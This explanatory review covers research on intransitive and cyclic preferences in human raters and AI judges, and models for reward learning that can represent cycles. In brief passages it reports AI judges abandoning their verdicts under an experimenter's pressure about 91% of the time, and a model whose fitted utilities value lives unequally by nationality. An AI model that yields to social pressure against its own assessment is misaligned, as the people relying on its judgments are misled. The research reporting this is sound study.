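His gambles had three equally likely prizes. In one set, X paid $15, $15 or $3, Y always paid $10, and Z paid $27, $5 or $5. If each gamble has its own draw, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Over 30 sessions, 22 students chose between the gambles in four such sets, and seven of them showed significant cyclic preferences at least part of the time. For these seven, the estimated share of cyclic patterns ranged from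 8% to 95%.

One student mostly gave answers that fitted a ranking, then gave answers that formed the same cycle in each of the last eight sessions. Yet this student's overall choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality for all four sets of gambles. This is good evidence that Regenwetter and colleagues' test can miss real cycles, although the student's data also fitted Birnbaum's own model poorly. Cycles were still the exception, and 20 of the 22 students most often gave answers that fitted a ranking. Change over time was a more common problem for a fixed scale. There was evidence that 14 students' true preferences shifted during the experiment, which lasted about two hours.

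In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) also need people to face the same choice many times, but they use response times to separate noise from preference. They rely on the well-established finding that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. They assume that a person feels a pull towards one option on each trial, and that its direction and strength vary from trial to trial. The underlying preference is the average pull. Choice rates alone may not show its direction, since someone might feel a weak pull towards x in 60% of trials and a strong pull towards y in the other 40%.

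Suppose we pick a cutoff time and count only the choices the person had made by then. These are the choices with the strongest pulls. If x was chosen at least as often as y at every cutoff, then at every level of strength there are at least as many pulls towards x as towards y, so the average pull cannot favour y. If y leads at some cutoff, the method is inconclusive.

Changing tastes cannot create a false cycle if each pull is the difference between two scores that the person holds at that moment. The average pulls are then differences between average scores, and these differences sum to zero around any loop, so the professor would pass this test.

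Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing datasets on gambles, with 60 and 30 participants. They considered every loop of gambles, including loops longer than three. On average per person:

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Loops in which the method settled every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those settled loops that were real cycles | 19% | 14% |
| Majority choices that formed a cycle, out of all loops | 21% | 15% |
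| Share of those majority cycles confirmed as real | 19% | 40% |

The unconfirmed majority cycles may be real or noise. The most common real cycles involved chains of small trade-offs. People might repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then return to the start by giving up much of that chance for a much larger prize. Tversky's gambles tend to produce a cycle in the opposite direction, but both kinds arise because people weight small and large differences differently.

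Together, the two newer methods provide good evidence that real cycles exist. They do not show how common cycles are between answers to ordinary queries, because researchers had chosen the gambles to study violations of transitivity. The better answer to a factual question is often better in every respect, so there is no trade-off to produce a cycle. A series of long answers, each slightly more detailed and slightly less clear than the last, is more like Tversky's gambles.

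### Consistent judges who form a cycle together

The professor held her three rankings on different days. If three judges hold them at the same time, their majority verdicts form the cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, so each comparison has log-odds of 0.69, which sum to 2.08 around the loop. These results are purely cyclic, so a reward model trained on them would give all three answers the same score, even though no judge is indifferent between any two of them.

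Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, examine how often this happens. They require only that a reward model score the majority's choice higher in each pair, a much weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry model imposes. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority's choices contain no cycle.

In the simplest case, at least three judges rank n answers at random, with every order equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

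1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

As a rough calculation, if three judges each rank three answers at random, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, of which 12 (5.6%) produce a cycle in the majority preference. If 300 answers are split into 100 separate trios, at least one cycle is almost certain, because the trios are independent and the probability that none is cyclic is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. But the expected share of cyclic trios is still 5.6%, however many answers there are, and a reward model can order the other trios correctly when it takes them one at a time.

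Random rankings are an extreme assumption, so Liu and colleagues also use the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others and each has a positive weight. A judge picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks from the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked. Cycles again become almost certain as the number of answers grows, provided that all the weights stay between two fixed limits. The constants now depend on those limits and on the number of judges.

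Liu and colleagues assume the Luce model, in which the odds that a judge ranks A above B equal the ratio of A's weight to B's. The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits exactly, and one scale describes the whole population. Cycles appear only because a small panel's majority sometimes differs from the population's when opinion is closely split. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that reward models will fail to represent human preferences accurately.

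With the weights that give rates of 73%, 73% and 88%, a panel of three judges produces a cycle among three answers about 1% of the time. Adding judges brings that probability closer to zero. In the random case, the population is evenly split on every pair, so it has no majority preference for a reward model to miss.

Adding judges does not remove Condorcet's cycle, because the cycle depends on three equal factions with particular rankings. The theorems exclude such factions by assuming that every judge draws from one shared random or Luce distribution. In a more relevant simulation, Liu and colleagues divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. This suggests that disagreement does not always cause cycles but does so often enough to matter, though real populations do not divide at random. If nearly everyone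 prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, that pair can't be part of a cycle unless two other pairs in it are much more evenly split.

### Whether judges have a preference to report

Everything so far assumes that judges know what they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine judgments. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or built an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. For example, people react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. In some experiments, people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher.

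The researchers looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. When one person had rated two nearly identical items, they called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale that both datasets used. The ratings were inconsistent in 20% of such cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

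One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, probably because they had no stable preference about a greeting. More worryingly, one rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, even though the requests differed only in wording.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistency biases the average towards leniency rather than just adding random noise.

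The scale itself could explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look reliable whether or not they have thought harder. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The comparison of wordings also rests on only seven pairs of prompts. Finally, these are ratings, which tend to be less steady than pairwise judgments. For example, someone who rates a greeting inconsistently may still reliably prefer it to an insult.

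In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers and sometimes explain their choice on the next page. For four of the pairs, that page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, but the participant defended it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness", and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

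The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because the swap came after the choice, and developers normally record the original choice. The page also showed only one of the two answers, so participants had to rely on memory to notice a swap. Some may have noticed without saying so, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps and some explanations described the answer originally chosen. Still, the result suggests that many choices were weakly held, and that a written explanation is poor evidence of why someone made a choice.

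In the same experiment, participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, the training dataset the pairs came from, only 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. By comparison, OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF before training to test how well reward models tolerate unreliable judgments. Reversing 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in a small model. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for the small model and about 33% for a larger one. Reversing 16% of labels has the same effect as replacing about a third of the judgments with coin tosses, because half the coin tosses would match the original label.

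The type of error mattered more than the number of errors. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the score gap almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. This is a problem if people are least reliable on close pairs. Random errors are much less harmful because, with enough data, they shrink the differences between scores without changing the order.

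Using AI judges instead of people does not easily solve the consistency problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when the experimenter said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that preferences are the right thing to measure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people work out their preferences from deeper values, and that these values may have no common measure. A judge's preferences may then be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of answers the judge neither prefers one nor finds them equally good.

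Suppose someone choosing between free trips to Paris and Rome picks each half the time. They would almost always take Rome plus one dollar over Rome alone. If they valued Paris and Rome exactly equally, the extra dollar should also make them choose Rome over Paris, but most people would probably still be torn. A Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce this pattern. If Rome plus a dollar beats Rome 99% of the time, its score must be 4.6 points higher than Rome's, and also 4.6 points higher than Paris's, because the two cities have equal scores. Birnbaum uses the same example to show that choice rates depend on more than the difference between two scores.

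Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding AI systems to standards that suit their social role, such as assistant, and that people with different values could agree on. Their argument is strongest for questions of value and weaker when one answer is simply wrong, which may be the case in a large share of the comparisons used in training.

### Teaching people to judge consistently

If people construct their preferences while answering, a developer may be able to influence how they construct them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple delivery game. Participants learned that a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

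People can reasonably judge a route in at least two ways. Under the partial-return model, the better route earns more points in the part shown, while under the regret model, its moves come closer to the best available. A route that stops to collect coins may win by the first standard, and one that heads efficiently for the destination but has not yet arrived may win by the second. Both models give each route a score, and the probability of choosing one route over another follows the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model.

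The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other:

- Displaying each route's points or regret next to it made judgments fit the chosen model better in both cases. This would rarely be possible in practice, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know what people value.
- Teaching people to calculate and apply one of the standards also worked in both cases, with ten participants in each group.
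- Changing the wording of the question helped only for some combinations of standard and setting.

Consistency with a preference model is useful only if the model captures what matters for the task. When people were trained in the regret standard, the reward functions learned from their judgments more often led to near-optimal driving. The reward functions learned after training in partial return performed comparatively poorly, even though the judgments matched the intended model more closely.

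The experiments also provide little evidence of what people value, because the researchers told everyone how many points each event was worth. The researchers changed how people turned those points into a verdict. The two standards differ because the judges see only part of a longer task. When judges compare single, complete answers from a language model, as they usually do, this difference largely disappears. A developer could still teach judges to put accuracy before style, for example, but the resulting consistency would partly reflect the developer's choice of rule.

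Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested whether the training carried over to a second domain. Participants learned one of the standards in the delivery game, then applied it to a new game with different point values, in which a spaceship has to reach Earth. Those who had learned partial return followed it more closely than an untrained group did, but those who had learned regret showed no such improvement.

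The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate in an unfamiliar game, and participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained participants already followed the regret standard more closely than trained participants followed partial return. Even in the successful case, participants had to learn the new game's points before they could judge its routes, so they carried over a method of comparison from the training but not the values to use in it.

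## Do AI judges' comparisons fit one scale, and does removing their cycles help?

AI judges now make many of the comparisons that developers learn preferences from. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such judging as a core part of training leading models such as Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. If a judge's verdicts contradict one another, a model trained on them learns from the contradictions.

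AI judges also rank finished models, often by comparing each model's answers with those of one baseline model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that such rankings depend on the baseline because the judges' preferences are not transitive. For example, a judge might prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A. With A as the baseline, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B, even though the judge prefers B to C when it compares them directly.

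### How often AI judges produce cycles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose the Cycle Incidence Rate, the share of queries for which a judge's verdicts on a fixed number of answers contain at least one cycle. With four answers per query, the rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, used ten answers per problem and found cycles in GPT-4o's verdicts for 64% of coding problems and 38% of mathematics problems.

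Much of this difference could come from the number of answers. Four answers contain four trios, and ten contain 120. If every trio had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, 4% of four-answer sets and 70% of ten-answer sets would contain a cycle. Real trios overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but a judge can be consistent on nearly every trio and still produce a cycle for most queries. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of trios, 62.5% of four-answer sets and practically all ten-answer sets.

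### The case for one scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single scale could describe language models' choices across a wide range of subjects. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, usually repeating each question ten times and always presenting the pair in both orders.

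The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm repeatedly picked pairs that had similar estimated scores and few comparisons so far. The researchers fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has both an average score μ(x) and its own amount of noise, the variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An outcome has a large variance if its value to the model fluctuates a lot from one answer to the next.

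More capable models came closer to having a single scale. They expressed firmer preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. Their choices contained fewer cycles, and in the largest models under 1% of sampled trios were cyclic. The fitted scores also predicted more of the choices left out of the fit. In free-form answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

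Sometimes a model picked the same letter regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o chose option A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and again when the two were swapped. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference, and counting such pairs as 50–50 made the scores predict held-out choices better. But GPT-4o might instead have been unable to compare the two, like the traveller torn between Paris and Rome. Distinguishing these explanations would require adding a small bonus to one option, which should settle the choice only if the model was indifferent. The increase from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large for this test because it could settle the choice in either case.

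This is good evidence that large models can rank varied outcomes with few contradictions. It is weaker evidence about AI judges, because they often have to choose between several competent answers to the same query, and many of the choices between outcomes were much easier.

### A test of every single ordering at once

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reach the opposite conclusion. They tested seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers and asked which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, a question from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs many times, using four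 wordings, both orders of each pair, and random letters as labels.

The researchers did not want their result to depend on the logistic curve, so they tested strong stochastic transitivity, which any single scale must satisfy if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the items by their average win rate, and take any three in that order as A, B and C.
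2. Measure how far A's win rate against C falls below the higher of the other two rates. With 73%, 73% and 60%, the shortfall is 13 points.
3. Average the shortfall over all trios.
4. Find the rising curve that best predicts win rates from differences in average win rate, use it to simulate 1,000 datasets of the same size, and see how often chance alone produces a shortfall as large as the real one.

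The models' shortfalls were nearly always too large to be due to chance. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The result also held within each combination of wording and order, so mixing prompts did not cause it.

However, the violations were usually small. The average shortfall beyond chance was typically about three percentage points, ranging from 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. A test with this much data can detect departures that hardly matter for ranking. The simulated curve is also only a proxy for "any single scale", and Chawla and colleagues justify it for scores that are fairly close together.

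The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Win rates of 73%, 73% and 60% contain no cycle, so they would count as transitive in Mazeika and colleagues' measure, but they fail the test for strong stochastic transitivity. The model in *Utility Engineering* can also fail this test because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, A and B have variances of 0.5, and C has a variance of 8.5. A then beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. The outcomes still have one set of average scores, and their order never reverses. Chawla and colleagues therefore rule out single scales with equal noise, but not single scales with unequal noise, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

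### Several orderings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model holds several orderings, all free of cycles, and draws on a different one from one answer to the next. Their mixture Bradley–Terry model expresses this as

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(aₖ − bₖ))) ]

For each comparison, the language model uses ordering k with probability πₖ. Then, with probability αₖ, it picks a winner at random, with equal chances. Otherwise, it follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores, aₖ and bₖ. A single ordering with α = 0.315 gives the earlier population, in which 31.5% of judgments were random and the rest fitted one scale. A mixture of three equally weighted orderings describes the professor who had a different ranking on each of three days.

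A mixture may include orderings that it hardly uses, so the researchers calculate an effective number of orderings:

effective number = e^(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ)

The effective number of orderings is 3 when three orderings have equal weight and 1 when one ordering has all the weight. For Moral Machine participants it was 2.57, with weights of about 59%, 26% and 15%. The first ordering favors children and pregnant women, and the second favors law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives.

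| | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97† | 1.11 |

The four figures marked † carry convergence warnings, meaning the fitting algorithm had not settled reliably on an answer. The researchers allowed at most five orderings, so figures near 5 are close to the maximum. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable with five.

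The mixture needed only one ordering in eight of the 28 cases, and one was nearly enough in a ninth. Yet the earlier test rejected a single ordering even in cases where the mixture needed only one, such as Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine. Failing that test is therefore poor evidence that a model has several orderings. Having a single ordering doesn't show that a model is competent, either. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models had one ordering of the isotopes because they had too little information about half-lives to produce competing answers.

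A better reason to believe in the mixture is that it predicts new comparisons. The researchers hid all the judgments on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture and a single scale to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture did at least as well as the single scale in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, although the fits for some models there used more than three orderings, so finding several orderings does not guarantee better predictions.

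The data also contain only one comparison per response, so the researchers never saw a model use a whole ordering. They inferred the orderings from how often each item won, assuming every ordering follows a logistic curve. They acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look the same.

### How to remove a cycle

Other researchers treat cycles as mistakes and remove them. They draw a preference graph, in which each answer is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser. If no path along the arrows leads back to its start, the graph is acyclic, and at least one ranking agrees with all the arrows.

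Suppose a judge's verdicts follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats B. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, the arrows form a cycle through B, C and E, another through B, D and E, and a longer one through all four. Removing the arrow from E to B breaks all three cycles, while any other repair needs at least two removals. The smallest repair therefore removes only the odd verdict. When the arrows have weights, such as the number of votes for a verdict, the usual aim is to break every cycle by removing arrows with the lowest total weight.

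Finding the best set is computationally hard for large graphs, so both Hu and colleagues and Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a fast approximation. It places unbeaten answers at the front of a line and answers that beat nothing at the back. From the rest, it repeatedly takes the answer with the highest number of wins minus losses. It then deletes every arrow that points backwards along the line.

This works poorly when the arrows in a cycle are equally strong. In Condorcet's cycle, removing any one arrow leaves the ranking of one of the three judges, so the repair arbitrarily favors one of three equal opinions.

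### Whether removal improves results

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ELSPR*, apply the idea to the data used to train AI judges. Their method finds groups of answers in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other, then discards comparisons that cause the cycles. Judges trained on the remaining data produced 13.8% less non-transitivity. People also checked a sample of the comparisons:

| | Discarded comparisons | Kept comparisons |
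|---|---|---|
| Agreement between human annotators | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| Agreement between the model and people | 51.2% | 80.6% |

The method evidently finds comparisons that are hard for people too. This is useful for a developer who wants clean labels, but it does not show why the annotators disagreed. The agreement rate falls whether annotators misread a long answer or want different things from it.

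Hu and colleagues combine the graphs of several judges, then remove the arrows with the lowest total weight. The method is named PGED in the version of their paper published in 2026, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*. In one experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and three much smaller judges compared them to select the best. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks, most of which have answers that can be checked.

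| How the answer was selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| No selection | 51.29 |
| Most votes from the three judges | 53.73 |
| Combined graph with cycles left in | 54.87 |
| Combined graph with cycles removed | 56.05 |

Removing cycles accounts for 1.2 of the 4.8 points gained, and the rest comes from having judges choose among ten answers. When Qwen2-72B judged its own answers, removing cycles raised the average by two points. Most of that gain came from one coding benchmark, where the score rose by eight points, compared with less than one on mathematics problems. These results are better evidence that removal is useful than a fall in the number of cycles, because they show that it helped find correct answers.

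Hu and colleagues also prove that the probability of their method recovering the true preferences approaches 100% as judges are added. The proof assumes that one true acyclic graph exists and that each judge independently reverses each arrow in that graph with a probability below one half. Real AI judges learn from similar text and often share biases, such as favoring long answers. Adding more judges would make a shared bias look more certain.

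Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested cycle removal by training Qwen3-14B on an AI judge's verdicts, five times with each method, and comparing the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult queries. Models trained on plain win rates scored 51.6 on average, and those trained after cycle removal scored 52.9. This difference is about two standard errors, so it may be real but is far from certain. HodgeRank, which fits a scale to all the comparisons without deleting any, scored 52.5, and the 0.4 gap between it and cycle removal could easily be chance. Any benefit may therefore come from fitting a consistent ranking rather than from deleting comparisons.

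### Noise or several sets of values?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues regard cycles mainly as random measurement error. They infer that the judge was uncertain rather than firmly mistaken, because reversing the suspect arrows worked less well than removing them. But reversal scored 51.0 and leaving the cycles alone scored 51.6, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

Chawla and colleagues see cycles as a sign of a "parliament of thoughts". A language model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from annotators who also disagree, so its answers may reflect different outlooks. If they are right, removing the weakest arrows would tend to remove the minority outlook's judgments, but if the cycles are noise, keeping them only adds errors to the training data.

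Repeating each comparison many times can separate some of these possibilities, because independent random errors average out and the cycles that depend on them fade. Chawla and colleagues found that inconsistencies remained when they repeated comparisons with the same wording and order, so random errors do not explain everything in their data. Such errors may still explain most cycles in datasets where a judge compares each pair only once.

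But repetition can't distinguish values from recurring mistakes. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Its correct rank among US cities is 19th. Factual tasks like this one show that a model can have several stable orderings because it misjudges particular items.

A more direct test would ask the model to compare or rank at least three items within one response, and repeat this many times. If the model uses one ordering per response, each response should be free of cycles, and the same few rankings should recur. Independent errors would produce scattered reversals, mostly between close items. If the preference itself is cyclic, the cycle should appear within single responses. However, making the judgments together may itself make them more consistent than separate comparisons would be.

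Even if the same rankings recurred, researchers would still need to link them to values. They could instruct the model to put children first, then check whether its cycles disappear and its choices match one of the fitted orderings. They could also test whether an ordering found in one set of dilemmas predicts choices in another. Chawla and colleagues have not independently validated their orderings, and suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. Until someone validates the orderings, deleting cycles seems easier to defend for coding and mathematics than for moral questions, where a weak arrow may reflect a real minority view.

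### Consistent verdicts that people would reject

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. Consistency can even improve while accuracy falls. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave one judge, Qwen3-32B, four differently worded sets of instructions and checked its verdicts against a benchmark's correct labels. Accuracy was lowest (76.8%) with the wording that produced the fewest cycles (2.3%) and highest (85.7%) with the wording that produced the most (6.7%). The researchers explain that cautious wordings lead the judge to declare more ties, and a tie adds no arrow that could form a cycle.

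On moral questions, a judge may be consistent because it leaves out some people's views. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B used a single ordering, which resembled the largest of three human orderings (rank correlation 0.68). Nothing in the model matched the other two, which together carry about 41% of the weight. A coherent scale can also offend nearly everyone. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's fitted scores imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

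## What can represent preferences that run in cycles?

Deleting a cycle makes sense only if the cycle is a mistake. If judges really do prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a model that predicts their verdicts has to give up the single scale. The Bradley–Terry model gets the log-odds of A beating B by subtracting one latent score from another. A more general model lets the log-odds s(A, B) be any function of the two answers that meets one condition:

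s(A, B) = −s(B, A)

This condition, called skew-symmetry, ensures that the probabilities of A beating B and B beating A sum to one. But it does not require the log-odds of A beating C to equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C, so there may be no ranking that agrees with all the judgments.

The most direct approach is to have a language model read both answers together and output the probability that one is preferred. This model can express any cycle, but it reads one answer before the other, so swapping them may change which one it rates higher and violate even skew-symmetry. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to read each pair separately and 100 answers form 4,950 pairs.

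### Answers as vectors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model. A language model reads each answer once, along with the query, and outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a score. In the simplest version, the vector has two coordinates. If A is (x₁, y₁) and B is (x₂, y₂), the log-odds of A beating B are

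s(A, B) = x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the log-odds, as skew-symmetry requires. The formula rotates A's vector by 90°, using a matrix called a skew-symmetric operator, and takes the dot product of the result with B's vector. When both vectors have length 1, the log-odds equal the sine of the counterclockwise angle from A to B.

Three vectors spaced 120° apart form a cycle:

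| Answer | Angle | Vector | Beats | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | B | sin 120° = 0.87 | 70% |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | sin 120° = 0.87 | 70% |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | sin 120° = 0.87 | 70% |

The log-odds sum to 2.60 around the loop, whereas latent scores would make them sum to zero. The model can also express stronger preferences. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide the log-odds by 0.1, which raises 0.87 to 8.7 and the corresponding probability from 70% to more than 99.9%.

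The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every answer has the same second coordinate. If A, B and C are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1), then A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2.

Larger versions of the model use several pairs of coordinates. Each pair forms a plane, and the model adds up the planes' log-odds, with weights that depend on the query. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough coordinates the model can reproduce any set of log-odds. For a fixed list with an even number of answers, it needs at most one coordinate per answer. A model with enough coordinates to fit any preferences doesn't summarise them, so the structure is compact only if the number of coordinates stays small. Zhang and colleagues used between two and eight.

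To compare 100 answers, the language model processes 100 texts, and each of the 4,950 comparisons then takes only a few multiplications. Averages take even less computation, because an answer's average log-odds against a group equal its log-odds against the group's average vector. For the three answers above, the average vector is zero, so all three tie with average log-odds of zero.

### Tests on constructed cycles

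To test whether the model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built some from UltraFeedback, in which an AI judge had rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers in which, for example, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. They labelled each pair by the one criterion that completed the cycle. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 items.

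The General Preference Model correctly predicted 100% of the verdicts in all four datasets, and a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A Bradley–Terry model ranks the options, and a ranking can get at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle right, so the most it could score on complete cycles is 67%. It came fairly close to that on three of the datasets, though Zhang and colleagues liken its results to random guessing.

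The experiment shows that the model can learn cycles when the data contain them. It does not show that people have cyclic preferences, because no judge gave these verdicts and the researchers changed the criterion from one pair to the next. A judge who weighed all four criteria together might have been able to rank the same answers. Even if people do switch criteria in this way, a vector model is not the only option. Each criterion's ratings form an ordinary scale, so a Bradley–Terry model that received the criterion as an input could reproduce every verdict.

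### Tests on ordinary comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each query has a better and a worse answer. With a 2-billion-parameter language model as the base, accuracy rose from 74.9% for Bradley–Terry to 82.3% for the best vector version. With an 8-billion-parameter base, it rose from 90.6% to 91.9%.

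These gains cannot come from representing cycles, since the benchmark has only one pair per query and one pair cannot form a cycle. They may come from easier training or from a weak baseline. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison with the same small base model, Bradley–Terry scored 79.8% and the best vector version 81.0%. The advantage fell from 7.4 points to 1.2, mostly because the Bradley–Terry model scored higher than before.

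The vector model had mixed results when Zhang and colleagues used it to train a language model. They tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of training, the vector model produced a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry in all four comparisons. But it also produced longer answers, which AI judges tend to favor. In the most extreme case, its answers averaged 3,249 tokens (word fragments), compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry. When the win rate was corrected for length, Bradley–Terry was ahead in all four comparisons.

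### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most sets of answers probably combine a ranking with a cycle, with one answer that is plainly best and several others that have different strengths. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that the General Preference Model handles this mixture badly because it uses the same vectors to represent both the ranking and the cycle.

A single plane cannot represent a cycle among answers A, B and C together with a fourth answer D that beats all three. In a plane, an answer beats only the answers whose vectors lie within the next 180° counterclockwise, and three vectors spaced 120° apart do not fit inside any half-circle. Adding a second plane solves this. The first plane represents the cycle, with D at its centre, where it neither wins nor loses. In the second plane, A, B and C share one position and D lies 90° clockwise from them, so D beats each of them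 with log-odds of 1.

The paper goes further and argues that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle makes it impossible to also represent a dominant answer. Its proof first fixes the cycle's vectors so that they repeat the same circle in every plane. A model that learns its own vectors isn't limited to that arrangement, and the two-plane solution works for a simple cycle of any length. The objection is therefore better read as a claim about what is easy to learn than about what can be represented.

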